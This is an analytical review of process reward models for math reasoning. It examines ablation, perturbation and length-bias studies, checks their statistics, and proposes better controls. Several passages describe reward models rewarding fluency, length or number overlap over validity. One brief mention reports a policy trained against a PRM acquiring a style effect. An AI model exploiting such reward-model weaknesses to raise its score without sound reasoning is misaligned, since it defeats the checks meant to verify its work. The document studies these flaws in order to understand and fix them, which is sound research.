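1. Successful step-level reward modelling does not require natural-language descriptions of the thought process.
2. Reward models do more than encourage correct calculation within a step. They can also assess logical coherence in mathematical language, which means whether a step follows from the earlier ones.
3. Reward models struggle to assess logical coherence in natural language.

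The second conclusion is favourable to PRMs, because logical errors are commonly thought to be harder to detect than numerical ones, and a PRM that only checked arithmetic would do little that a calculator can't. The math-only model supports this conclusion, since it outperformed the newest-equation model on both benchmarks with both base models.

### Whether the prose makes no difference

A high p-value does not show that two models perform equally well. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that a non-significant result is an absence of evidence for a difference, and that noisy data can lead to one even when the difference is real.

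The size of the test sets gives an idea of the noise. An accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ problems has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With DeepSeek-Math as the base, full context scored 0.38 percentage points higher than math only on GSM8K, with a 95% confidence interval of about −2.3 to +3.0. An accuracy of 86% on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems has a standard error of about 0.96 points, so the difference between two such accuracies, treated as independent, has a standard error of about 1.35 points. The top of the interval is almost two fifths of the full-context model's total gain. On MATH, which has 5,000 test problems, the interval for the same difference is about −3.0 to +0.9.

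The t-tests are hard to relate to the table. On GSM8K, full context did better than math only with DeepSeek-Math and worse with Qwen2, but both t values are negative (−0.14 and −0.18). The signs don't match the table on MATH either, where both t values are positive (0.77 and 0.79). Ma and colleagues probably ran the tests on the 20 repeated runs shown in a box plot, although the text does not identify the samples. Repeated runs show how much the search varies, but not how much retraining the reward models would change the results.

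Because both models answer the same questions, a more informative test could average each question's results over those 20 runs and then compare the models question by question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of paired comparison. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows how much noise pairing and averaging remove. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 4 points by the formula above, and pairing and averaging together reduce the error of a comparison to between 1 and 2 points.

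To show that prose makes no practical difference, researchers would then need an equivalence test, such as the one Lakens (2017) describes in *Equivalence Tests*. They would first decide how large a difference would matter. If they chose one percentage point, they would run two one-sided tests, one to reject a loss of more than a point and one to reject a gain of more than a point. The models count as equivalent only if both tests succeed. By the rough calculation above, all four comparisons in the table would fail even with a margin of two points.

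The results still make a large benefit from prose unlikely. Averaged over the four comparisons, math-only input did 0.26 points better than full context. A reward model can evidently work about as well without the prose, at least on these problems and with this policy.

### Whether the full-context model uses the prose

The math-only model was trained separately, without the thoughts, and may have learned to compensate for their absence. Its result therefore does not show that the full-context model ignores the thoughts.

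Researchers have faced the same problem in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Models that receive only the hypothesis often get the answer right because its wording hints at the answer. This suggested that models trained on both sentences ignored the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this by picking examples that a model could solve from partial input or from word patterns and editing the context so that the correct answer changed. For the hypothesis that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert, they changed the premise from a girl walking an ox in a green field to a girl on an ox in the Sahara.

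A model trained on the original data and given both sentences usually adjusted its answer. It was right on 76% to 90% of the edited examples for five of the six kinds of change in the main dataset, and on 42% when the correct answer changed from "neutral" to "implied". Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a partial-input model's success shows that a full-input model might ignore the rest of the input, but doesn't prove that it does.

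The same caution applies to the PRMs. The full-context model may use the thoughts when they conflict with the equations but gain little from them otherwise. The thoughts are also largely redundant in this set-up, because the equations result from carrying them out. For example, 48 − 18 already shows that the instruction was to subtract. The prose still shapes the solution, because the policy writes thoughts during the search whether or not the reward model receives them.

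### What the earlier equations contribute

A large part of the math-only model's gain remains when it receives only the newest equation.

| Base model and benchmark | Math-only gain | Newest-equation gain | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K | 7.35 | 3.64 | 50% |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH | 8.48 | 6.30 | 74% |
| Qwen2, GSM8K | 5.31 | 3.18 | 60% |
| Qwen2, MATH | 3.94 | 1.92 | 49% |

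So about 49% to 74% of the improvement does not require comparing a step with the earlier steps. Some of it may come from checking arithmetic. A single "equation" may also contain a chain of equalities, such as the prompt's example $(9+1)^3 = 10^3 = 1000$, so there is still some reasoning to check within the step.

The earlier equations add 3.71 and 2.18 points with DeepSeek-Math, and 2.13 and 2.02 with Qwen2. Ma and colleagues report no significance tests for these differences. By the same rough calculation as before, all but the Qwen2 difference on GSM8K are larger than chance would usually produce. All four differences are positive, so the earlier equations probably help.

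It is less clear that the earlier equations help because the reward model assesses logical coherence. Ma and colleagues define coherence as whether a step follows logically from the previous steps, but they measure it by whether access to the earlier equations improves the search, and that improvement could have several other causes.

A correct step often begins with the result of the previous one, as 48 − 18 does after 4 × 12 = 48. A reward model could therefore learn to reward repeated numbers without learning whether the operation makes sense. It would then give the same credit to 48 ÷ 18, which is useless here.

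In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) show why removing parts of the input would not expose such a pattern. They put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, chosen so that only the combination identified the answer. A model that received both sentences could get every answer right without understanding either. The effect also appeared in real data, where a model that received only the hypothesis scored 70.1%, and adding the last noun of the premise, which tells a human reader almost nothing, raised the score to 74.6%. Similarly, a model can detect that two equations share a number only if it receives both.

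The earlier equations also show whether a step makes progress. If the policy writes 4 × 12 = 48 a second time, the equation is still true but brings the solution no closer to the answer. The math-only model can detect this repetition, but the newest-equation model cannot. Avoiding repetition is useful in a search, but the repeated step is still valid.

The last alternative explanation is that the math-only model may do better partly because its training data made more sense. A node's value depends on the whole prefix, so a correct equation can have a low value because of an error two steps earlier. Ma and colleagues compared nodes within each tree, but they do not say that both nodes in a pair had to share a prefix. If many pairs came from different branches, the newest-equation model was often trained on preferences whose cause was missing from its input. During the greedy search, all five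 candidates share the same earlier steps, so an earlier error cannot favour one over another.

### Why the next-thought model does worse

Ma and colleagues base their third conclusion on the next-thought model, but that model does not isolate natural language, because its input includes all the earlier equations. The input omits only the newest equation, so the model has to score a plan before the policy carries it out.

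The value of a thought is an average over the calculations that might follow:

$$Q(s_i, T_{i+1}) = \sum_{E} P(E \mid s_i, T_{i+1})\; V(s_i, T_{i+1}, E)$$

Here $P$ is the chance that the calculating model writes $E$. Suppose the model carries out "subtract the markers that the teacher keeps" correctly 80% of the time. If a correct subtraction leads to a state worth 0.9 and a wrong one leads to a state worth 0.1, the thought is worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

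The tree search carries out each proposed thought only once instead of measuring that average, so the thought's value is either 0.9 or 0.1, depending on whether the calculation was right. If the policy proposes the same subtraction twice and gets it wrong once, the two identical thoughts have values 0.8 apart. This exceeds the required gap of 0.7, so the pair enters the training data. The full-context model can learn from it because the two equations differ, but the next-thought model receives the same input twice with opposite labels.

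Feng and colleagues built a dataset with this property. They copied every hypothesis three times and gave each copy a different label, so no model that received only the hypothesis could do better than chance, however well it understood hypotheses. How often such conflicts occurred in the tree search is unknown, but the calculating model used a sampling temperature of 0.7, so its replies probably varied somewhat. If such conflicts were common, even a reader who understood the prose perfectly would find the preferences hard to predict.

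The policy may also propose five thoughts that are usually all reasonable, in which case choosing among them cannot raise accuracy much.

The next-thought model trained from Qwen2 did gain 3.26 points on GSM8K, slightly more than the newest-equation model (3.18) and about twice the standard error. It gained almost nothing on MATH, and the next-thought model trained from DeepSeek-Math gained little on either benchmark. Qwen2 is a general model, so it may handle prose better than a mathematics specialist, but one result out of four is weak evidence for that. The result does cast doubt on a general claim that reward models cannot learn from prose.

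### Whether the math-only model receives the problem

The phrase "math only" suggests that the reward model receives only equations. GSM8K problems are almost entirely prose, so if the input also includes the problem, the model still receives prose.

The paper's definitions don't specify how much of the problem the math-only model receives. Ma and colleagues use $s_0$ for the root of the tree, which is the problem, and the math-only model's input starts at $E_0$. $E_0$ could be the whole problem or only the mathematical expressions in it, which for most GSM8K problems would be almost nothing. The results table shows whether each model receives the earlier and the new thoughts and equations, but it has no column for the problem. Read literally, the definition of the newest-equation model, $V_3(E_i)$, leaves the problem out.

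If the math-only model receives the problem, it can compare the equations with the problem's wording, so the experiment shows that a PRM can work without the policy's explanations, but not without natural language. If the model doesn't receive the problem, it cannot determine whether 4 × 12 = 48 answers a question about markers or one about eggs. Search guided by it would still have gained almost as much as search guided by the full-context model, which would suggest that most of the benefit comes from checking whether each equation is correct and consistent with the others.

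### What search accuracy can show

Both the training labels and the evaluation depend on final answers, so a reward model can do well on both without judging whether any step is valid. If Llama-3-8B-Instruct usually reaches the correct answer after a certain mistake but often fails after a certain valid step, choosing the mistake will make the search more accurate.

The transfer to Llama-3-70B-Instruct is some evidence against the most extreme version of this. A larger policy should recover from different mistakes than the smaller one does, so a score based only on the smaller policy's recoveries would probably transfer less well. But the two policies belong to the same model family, and many of the same steps may be difficult for both, in which case step value would transfer too.

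Ma and colleagues do not report a comparison of the scores with human judgements of each step, which would be a more direct test. Their results show that equations are enough to train a reward model that is useful for guiding search, but not how often the model scores a valid step higher than an invalid one.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Some controls require no new reward models. In the same search, a calculator that rejects any candidate with wrong arithmetic could replace the newest-equation model. If this raised accuracy on GSM8K by about 3.6 points, checking arithmetic alone could account for the newest-equation model's gain. Choosing among the candidates at random would show whether the search set-up affects accuracy without a useful score.

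To test whether the full-context model uses the prose, researchers could follow Srikanth and Rudinger and edit one part of the input while keeping the rest. For example, they might leave 48 − 18 = 30 unchanged but alter the thought to "Add the markers that the teacher buys later." A model that uses the thoughts should then give a lower score. They should also try rewordings that preserve the thought's meaning, because if the score falls just as much after those, the model is responding to the change in wording rather than the contradiction.

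A similar edit would test coherence. After 4 × 12 = 48, the researchers could offer 48 − 18 = 30 and 48 ÷ 18 = 2.67 as alternative next steps. Both reuse the previous result and are arithmetically correct to two decimal places, so a model that only matches numbers would have no basis for scoring the subtraction higher. The input must include the problem, because the equations alone don't show that division is wrong here. The researchers could also include steps that correctly use a number from much earlier in the solution, which a model that checks only for the latest result would tend to score too low.

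Other questions require retraining. Training four models, with and without the problem and with and without the thoughts, would separate the effects of the two kinds of prose. Training the newest-equation model only on pairs with a shared prefix would show how much of its disadvantage comes from confusing labels. To test the third conclusion, one model could receive the equations written out in words ("forty-eight minus eighteen equals thirty"), which changes the language but not the content. The next-thought model would also need better labels, which the search could produce by carrying out each thought ten times and averaging the results. Choosing the thought with the highest average during the test would then show how much a perfect score could help.

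Finally, the trained models could score pairs of steps in which the invalid step has the higher value, such as a false subtraction that the policy usually corrects and a valid equation that it usually fails to solve. A model of step value should score the subtraction higher, and a model of validity should score the equation higher.

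## Whether the score depends on the problem being solved

A valid step must follow from the problem as well as from the earlier steps. In the markers problem, 4 × 12 = 48 is a valid first step because the teacher buys 4 boxes of 12. If she bought 7 boxes, the same step would be invalid, even though the solution would look just as good on its own. So a PRM can measure validity only if its score depends on the problem as well as the solution.

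### The perturbation test

To find out whether a finished PRM does this, researchers can score a solution, change one part of the input, and score it again. Unlike Ma and colleagues' experiment, this requires no new training. If only the problem changes, any difference in score must come from the problem. The test works for any reward model. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), for example, a general-purpose reward model gave identical responses higher scores when the demographic attribute in the prompt was white or male.

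If changing the problem makes a correct solution wrong, a good PRM's score should fall close to 0. If the change only rewords the problem without changing its meaning, the score should stay the same. The score is harder to interpret when the problem is deleted, because the solution is then neither right nor wrong.

Deleting the problem can change the scores without changing which solution best-of-N picks. If every candidate's score falls by 0.3, the choice stays the same. But if two candidates score 0.52 and 0.50, lowering only the higher score by 0.03 reverses the choice.

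### Removing and replacing parts of the input

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) applied the test to four open reward models. Two are PRMs from the Skywork-o1-Open series, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The other two, a PRM and an ORM, come from the RLHFlow project and build on Llama-3.1-8B. For the PRMs, the researchers used the last step's score as the score of the whole solution.

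They made six kinds of edit:

- **Question removed:** only the solution remains.
- **First half removed:** the question and the later steps remain.
- **Last half removed:** the question and the earlier steps remain.
- **All steps removed:** only the question and the boxed final answer remain.
- **Question shuffled:** the solution appears with a different question from the set.
- **Numbers changed:** random values replace the numbers in the question.

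To measure the changes in score, they sampled 32 solutions per question from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and scored them with the smaller Skywork PRM. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH500 (500 problems from MATH), OlympiadBench and an English version of China's 2023 college entrance exam. For each solution they computed $|r - r^*|$, the absolute difference between the original score and the new one.

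They plot these differences and rank them without giving averages. Removing the question generally changed the scores least. Removing the last steps often changed them more than removing the first steps, and removing all the steps changed them most. Among edits to the question, shuffling had a moderate effect and changing the numbers had the largest, especially on GSM8K.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that researchers have overstated the role of understanding the problem. They also see the models' strong sensitivity to missing steps as a sign that they rely on learned patterns.

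A change in score when steps are removed is weak evidence about whether the score depends on the problem, because any checker would score a solution differently with half of it gone. *CRoS* (2026) raises a similar objection to tests that cut steps out of a language model's reasoning to see whether its answer changes. Such tests mix up what the steps contribute to the answer with how much information the cut removes. If a PRM estimates step value, cutting the last half of a solution also leaves it with the score it had halfway through, which should often be lower than the final score because the policy could still go wrong.

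### Effects on ranking and selection

Xu and colleagues also measured how far each edit reordered the candidates for a question. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. For $n$ candidates without ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the number of places a candidate moves. With four candidates, swapping the top two gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Swapping the bottom two gives 0.8 as well, but only the swap at the top affects best-of-N.

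Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote between 4 and 32 solutions to each question in MATH500 and OlympiadBench, and the smaller Skywork PRM ranked them. At every number of solutions, removing the question changed the ranking less than the other edits did. Removing the first half of the steps changed it much more, and shuffling the questions also had a noticeable effect.

Shuffling the questions should change the ranking of the candidates. Every candidate is wrong when paired with the wrong question, so a perfect checker would score them all near 0, and any remaining order would be arbitrary.

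The best-of-N results show how much the edits reduce accuracy. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over GSM8K, MATH500, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math. The Skywork PRMs chose among 16 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the RLHFlow models chose among 8 from a 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model.

| Input to the reward model | Skywork PRM, 1.5B | Skywork PRM, 7B | RLHFlow ORM | RLHFlow PRM |
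|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Question removed | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half removed | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Last half removed | 64.6 | 65.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Question shuffled | 65.4 | 64.5 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

Two of the published averages for the larger Skywork PRM do not match the four benchmark scores. With the last half removed, the scores average 65.5, but the published average is 64.5. With shuffled questions, they average 64.5, but the published average is 64.7.

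Xu and colleagues point out that removing the question lowered accuracy with the smaller Skywork PRM by only 0.4 points. But selection had added only 2.1 points, and a score with no information in it would do about as well as a random pick, so removing the question could hardly have reduced accuracy by more than that. Differences this small are also hard to tell from chance. An accuracy of 85% on 500 problems has a standard error of 1.6 points, and on MATH500 the smaller PRM did slightly better without the question (86.0%) than with it (85.4%).

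With the Llama policy, selection has much more room to improve accuracy. Selection with the full input added 10.4 points with the ORM and 8.2 with the PRM. Removing the question reduced those gains by 3.0 and 1.9 points, or 29% and 23%. On GSM8K alone, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 68.6% with the ORM and from 69.1% to 64.6% with the PRM. If the test used all 1,319 problems, these losses are about 3.5 and 2.5 times their standard errors. Removing the question lowered accuracy about as much as removing the first half of the solution. The results with this policy do not support the claim that the question matters little, although Xu and colleagues call the loss minor.

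With shuffled questions, the gain disappeared. A reward model that ignored the question would have given each solution the same score as before, and the whole gain would have remained. Both averages fell slightly below the baseline of 24.8, possibly because the baseline solutions were sampled at a lower temperature than the best-of-N candidates. In that case, a random pick among the candidates would do worse than the baseline. The paper gives a sampling temperature of 0.8 for the candidates but no separate setting for the baseline.

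### Why a missing problem may change little

A solution often restates its problem. Suppose a reader sees only this solution: "4 boxes of 12 markers make 48. She keeps 18, so 30 are left. Each of the 3 classes gets 10." The reader can reconstruct nearly everything in the markers problem and check the solution against that reconstruction. The reader needs the question mainly to catch a misreading, such as a solution that starts from 5 boxes.

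This can be put in terms of probabilities. Xu and colleagues define the ideal score as the probability that solution $y$ is correct given problem $x$. Without the problem, the best possible score is an average over all the problems that $y$ might be answering:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid y) = \sum_x P(x \mid y)\; P(\text{correct} \mid x, y)$$

If every solution in a set is internally correct but 1% misread their problem, a perfect checker given the problem scores those 0 and the rest 1. Without the problem, it cannot distinguish them and scores them all 0.99. Removing the problem therefore changes the score by 0.01 for 99% of the solutions and by 0.99 for the other 1%, an average of about 0.02. If 10% of the solutions misread their problem, the average change is 0.18.

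So even a checker that makes full use of the problem can show a small average change when the problem is missing. The size of the change depends on how often the policy misreads problems. A 1-billion-parameter model probably misreads them more often than a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, which would help explain why removing the problem did more harm with the Llama policy.

Changing the problem instead of deleting it, as Srikanth and Rudinger did with their premises, avoids this difficulty.

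### How PRM-BiasBench tests changes in meaning

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, give average score changes for edits of this kind. Their benchmark, PRM-BiasBench, contains thousands of pairs, each made of a solution from ProcessBench and an edited version. They tested the 7-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which is the model that Zhang and colleagues trained on filtered labels. Four types of edit change the meaning or remove the question:

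- **Question removed:** the PRM receives only the solution.
- **Question shuffled:** a solution about how far Jeff walks to work appears with a question about the length of a red rope.
- **Numbers changed:** in the original problem, Jeff's work is 3 miles away and he walks there and back 5 times a week. The new problem has 8 miles and 7 times, so the answer rises from 30 miles to 112, but the solution still uses the old numbers.
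- **False assumption inserted:** in a solution about remainders, a new sentence assumes that *a* and *b* are both greater than 20.

The other four types change only wording, length or order within a step, and they barely moved the scores.

GPT-4o, a general language model from OpenAI, wrote the edits. An automatic check first confirmed that each pair contained the intended change, for example that the numbers no longer matched. The researchers then inspected by hand every pair whose score had changed by more than 0.5 and discarded any in which they found a confounding factor.

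This second stage depends on the result the benchmark is meant to measure. If GPT-4o inserted an assumption that is harmless or even true, a good PRM would not change its score, and the pair would never reach a human reviewer. Such faulty pairs stay in the data and make the PRMs look less sensitive than they are.

The table gives the mean change in score, with the standard deviation in brackets.

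| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Question removed | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Question shuffled | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Numbers changed | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| False assumption inserted | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |

Changing the numbers had the largest effect on both PRMs, by a wide margin for the Skywork PRM. The Qwen PRM's score fell by 0.85 on average. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the original solutions must have averaged at least 0.85, and the average after the problem changed was at most 0.15. The Skywork PRM's score fell by 0.45 on average, so the original solutions could have averaged as little as 0.45, and the smaller fall may partly reflect a lower starting point.

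Tiwari and colleagues conclude, partly from their experiments with training a policy, that current PRMs detect fluency and do not verify reasoning. An earlier version of *Reward Under Attack* made the weaker claim that PRMs can overlook logical errors when a solution remains fluent. The results from changing the numbers fit the weaker claim better, because the score fell even though the solution was exactly as fluent as before. A PRM that measured only fluency would not have lowered the score.

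The two columns are not directly comparable because the solution scores were calculated differently. Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score for the Qwen PRM, which was trained to locate the first error, and the last step's score for the Skywork PRM, which estimates the chance of success. The difference matters most for the inserted assumption, since one bad sentence is enough to lower the minimum. But if the rest of the solution ignores that sentence and still reaches the right answer, the chance of success has hardly changed, and the Skywork PRM's small change in score may be accurate as an estimate of step value. *EST-PRM* (2026) also found differences among five public PRMs when the edits did not affect correctness.

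### Where the text and the table disagree

Parts of Tiwari and colleagues' discussion do not match these averages. In their text and a figure caption, they write that the Skywork PRM penalises shuffled questions, with a peak at a score change of about −0.8, while the Qwen PRM largely fails to detect them. In the table, however, the Qwen PRM's score falls more on average.

The Skywork figures also leave little room for a peak at −0.8. Cantelli's inequality limits how much of a distribution can lie far to one side of its mean. With a standard deviation $\sigma$, the share that lies at least $t$ below the mean is at most

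$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + t^2}$$

With a mean change of −0.20, a fall of 0.8 is 0.6 below the mean. With $\sigma$ = 0.25, at most 0.0625 / 0.4225, or about 15%, of the pairs can have fallen that far. At least 85% must have fallen by less than 0.8, so the table does not support the claim that the Skywork PRM reliably penalises the mismatch.

According to a caption in the appendix, the Qwen PRM misses false assumptions, but its score falls by an average of 0.78 when one is inserted. The main text describes two groups of pairs, one where the score falls by 1 and one where it barely changes. If every pair belonged to one of these groups, that average would mean 78% were in the first. The PRM would then miss about a fifth of the inserted assumptions, which is a real weakness, but a much smaller one than the caption suggests.

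The Skywork PRM's scores also have the same mean and standard deviation for removed and shuffled questions, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. Recomputing the averages from the released data would show whether the table or the text is right. Until then, the results for changed numbers are the safest to use, because the table and the appendix caption are consistent on them: the Qwen PRM penalises changed numbers strongly and the Skywork PRM less so.

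### What "consistency" can mean

Xu and colleagues use "consistency" both for agreement among the steps of a solution and for agreement between the solution and its question. Agreement among the steps cannot explain why the score falls when only the question changes, because the steps stay the same. Agreement with the question is part of what makes a step valid, so responding to it is part of what a PRM should do.

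A PRM might lower its score when the numbers in a question change only because the solution now shares fewer numbers with the question. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists overlap between query and response among the known biases of general reward models, and measures it as the share of the response's tokens that also occur in the query.

But the Qwen PRM's score fell by only 0.32 with shuffled questions, compared with 0.85 with changed numbers. Xu and colleagues found the same order with the smaller Skywork PRM. Overlap alone can't explain this order, because a shuffled question, such as one about a rope, has even less in common with Jeff's solution than a question about Jeff with new numbers.

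This order is the best evidence in either study that something is wrong with how the PRMs score solutions. A solution to a different problem is no more valid than one with the wrong numbers, so both should score near 0. One explanation is that the PRMs penalize details that contradict each other. "3 miles" in the solution contradicts "8 miles" in the question, while the length of a rope doesn't contradict anything about Jeff. Training data could cause this, because policies sometimes miscopy a number but rarely answer an unrelated question, so the data would contain many examples of the first error and few of the second.

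Edits that keep the numbers and the topic would test this further. For example, the teacher could find another 18 markers instead of keeping 18 back. The numbers in the original solution would still match the problem, but the correct solution would now add, giving each class 22 markers. If the PRM only compares numbers, its score for the original solution will not change. Researchers could also keep all the facts but change the question to ask how many markers the classes receive in total. The step 48 − 18 = 30 would still be valid and would now give the answer, but a solution that ends with "The answer is 10" would be wrong.

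As a control, Srikanth and Rudinger ran a simple model based on word patterns on their edited examples. It was right on only 16% of them in one dataset and 24% in the other, so matching words could not explain the main model's success. A score based only on shared words and numbers could serve as a similar control for PRMs.

These tests should also report the score of every step. Both studies reduce each solution to one number, which does not show where the score fell. If the problem is changed so that the teacher buys 7 boxes instead of 4, the score should fall at step 1, where the solution misstates the number of boxes. If only the request changes, the earlier steps should keep their high scores and the score should fall where the solution states its final answer.

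## How length and wording change the score

A PRM that measures validity should give short and wordy versions of the same step the same score. Results are mixed on whether PRMs do this. One study found that longer steps score higher, another found almost no change, and a third found that a language-model judge is harsher on long steps.

### Evidence that longer steps score higher

Zheng and colleagues lengthened solutions either by repeating the text of each step within that step or by having DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, rewrite each step to be slightly longer. They told the model to keep the number of steps the same and leave any mistakes uncorrected.

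They then scored the original and longer steps with the same PRM and plotted score against length. The longer steps consistently scored higher, but the paper doesn't give an average change in score, so the size of the effect is unclear. DeepSeek also reworded the longer steps, so both the new wording and the added length may have raised the scores.

In a manual check of 300 pairs, the rewrite kept the original meaning in 95.3% and changed it in about 14 pairs. A higher score may be correct if the rewrite fixes a mistake or spells out an inference that the original skipped.

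### The causal graph

Zheng and colleagues separate the possible influences on a step's score in a causal graph, where an arrow means that one thing directly affects another:

- **Step → correctness → score** is the path that a PRM should use.
- **Step → length → score** is the spurious path.
- **Noise → score** covers other influences, such as fluency.

To remove the spurious path, they compare the step with an imaginary one of the same length but without its correct content:

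$$P(c, n, \ell) - P(c^*, n^*, \ell)$$

Here $P$ is the PRM's score, $c$ is correctness, $n$ is noise, $\ell$ is length, and asterisks mark reference values. If length adds the same amount to both scores, it cancels out. But even a perfect correction of this kind would leave the effect of fluency in the score, because $n$ also differs between the two terms.

### The corrected score

Nobody can observe the imaginary step, so Zheng and colleagues estimate its score. Their method, CoLD, calculates a corrected score

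$$r^*(x) = r_\theta(x)\,\sigma(b_\phi(\tilde{x})) - c\,\sigma(b_\phi(\tilde{x})) - \alpha\,\ell(x)$$

where

- $r_\theta(x)$ is the PRM's score.
- $b_\phi(\tilde{x})$ is the output of the bias estimator, a separate language model with 0.5 billion parameters. The function $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1.
- $c$ is now a constant that sets the strength of the correction (it no longer stands for correctness).
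- $\alpha\,\ell(x)$ is the length penalty, with $\ell(x)$ the number of tokens in the step. At $\alpha = 0.0001$, the setting that matches the main results, 100 extra tokens cost 0.01.

The bias estimator should respond to length and wordiness but not to the mathematics, so the researchers scramble its input by shifting each token's number in the vocabulary by up to five places. The scrambled text, $\tilde{x}$, makes little sense but has as many tokens as the original.

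The first two terms combine into $\sigma(b_\phi)\,(r_\theta - c)$. Suppose the PRM scores a step 0.9, and wordier phrasing raises $\sigma(b_\phi)$ from 0.5 to 0.8. With $c = 1.1$, the result falls from −0.10 to −0.16, as intended. With $c = 0.7$, it rises from 0.10 to 0.16, so the correction rewards wordiness in steps that score above $c$. Setting $c = 0.7$ gave the best accuracy with one of the three policies, so it is doubtful that the gain there came from removing length bias.

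The third part of CoLD trains the PRM and the bias estimator jointly. One term of the training objective matches the product $r_\theta\,\sigma(b_\phi)$ to the correctness labels. A second pushes the correlation between the PRM's score and step length towards zero, and a third makes the estimator's output correlate strongly with length.

The second part is stricter than the definition of length bias. If short steps are more often invalid, an accurate score should correlate with length across different steps. Only two versions of the same step should get the same score.

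### How much the correction helps

Zheng and colleagues tested CoLD with best-of-16 on MATH500 and on GSM-Plus, a set of word problems designed to test robustness. They trained their own PRM on PRM800K and scored each solution by its lowest step score. Lengths in the table are averages for the selected solutions.

| Policy | Benchmark | Accuracy, % (before → after) | Length (before → after) |
|---|---|---|---|
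| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | MATH500 | 44.8 → 49.2 | 555.7 → 313.2 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | GSM-Plus | 71.0 → 73.8 | 324.6 → 202.5 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MATH500 | 37.0 → 37.2 | 555.2 → 376.3 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | GSM-Plus | 59.5 → 61.4 | 335.5 → 238.6 |
| MuggleMath-13B | MATH500 | 30.4 → 31.4 | 411.1 → 309.2 |
| MuggleMath-13B | GSM-Plus | 59.1 → 60.3 | 287.9 → 243.3 |

On MATH500, the gain is 22 problems out of 500 with the Llama policy but only one with MetaMath-Mistral. Another table in the paper makes the MetaMath-Mistral gain look much larger because it lists the uncorrected accuracy as 30.4%, which is the figure for MuggleMath.

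Each question had 16 candidates, 8 original solutions and a lengthened version of each. Choosing an original over its lengthened version shortens the selected solution but normally leaves the answer the same. Part of the reduction in length therefore comes from the test's design, since ordinary best-of-N candidates would not include solutions that state everything twice.

With the Llama policy on MATH500, most of the accuracy gain came without making solutions much shorter. Joint training and the bias estimator, without a length penalty, gave 48.2% accuracy at an average length of 494.9. Adding the penalty shortened the selected solutions to an average of 313.2 but raised accuracy by only one more point. The penalty alone left accuracy at 44.8%.

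Zheng and colleagues also applied the bias estimator and penalty to three existing PRMs without retraining them. Across three policies and two benchmarks, accuracy rose in 12 of the 18 comparisons, fell in five and stayed the same in one. The largest fall was from 43.2% to 42.0%, when EurusPRM scored MetaMath-Mistral's solutions to MATH500, even though the selected solutions became about a quarter shorter.

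CoLD also raised accuracy on MATH500 with stronger policies, from 85.2% to 90.4% with Qwen3-Next-80B and from 89.6% to 91.6% with DeepSeek-v3.1. The corrected PRM averaged 60.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for Zhang and colleagues' PRM trained on PRM800K, so the correction doesn't seem to make a PRM worse at finding errors.

### Evidence that wording barely matters

PRM-BiasBench, the benchmark of edited solutions from the previous section, includes four types of edit that preserve meaning. For example, one edit moves the sum 2 + 2 = 4 from the end of a step about Josh's apples to the beginning, before the reasons for it. The table gives the average score changes that Tiwari and colleagues measured, with standard deviations in brackets.

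| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Made wordier | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Made more concise | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these PRMs have largely overcome the length and style biases seen in outcome reward models, although they found a style effect after training a policy to raise its PRM score.

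Making a solution wordier and making it more concise both lowered the average score slightly. If length were the main influence, the two edits should have moved the score in opposite directions. The difference between the two edits' average scores is a better estimate of the length effect. It is zero for the Qwen PRM and 0.01 in favour of wordier text for the Skywork PRM. The small fall after both edits could come from rewriting itself or from a ceiling effect, since a solution that scores 0.99 can fall much further than it can rise.

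The standard deviations limit how many large score changes in opposite directions could be averaging out to near zero. By Chebyshev's inequality, with a standard deviation of 0.02, at most (0.02/0.10)² = 4% of the pairs can have a score change that differs from the average by 0.10 or more. Making solutions wordier therefore had little effect on nearly all of the Qwen PRM's scores. For the Skywork PRM, the same limit is 36%, so length could have had a larger effect on some solutions' scores.

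One of the benchmark's published examples shows how hard it is to change only the wording. The original step divides both sides of an equation by 4 to get 8x/4 = 12/4, then wrongly concludes that x = 3 instead of 1.5. The wordier version makes the same mistake but also writes out the equation 8x = 12, which could make the mistake easier to detect. If the wordier version scores lower, that might be because the error is clearer, not because the step is longer.

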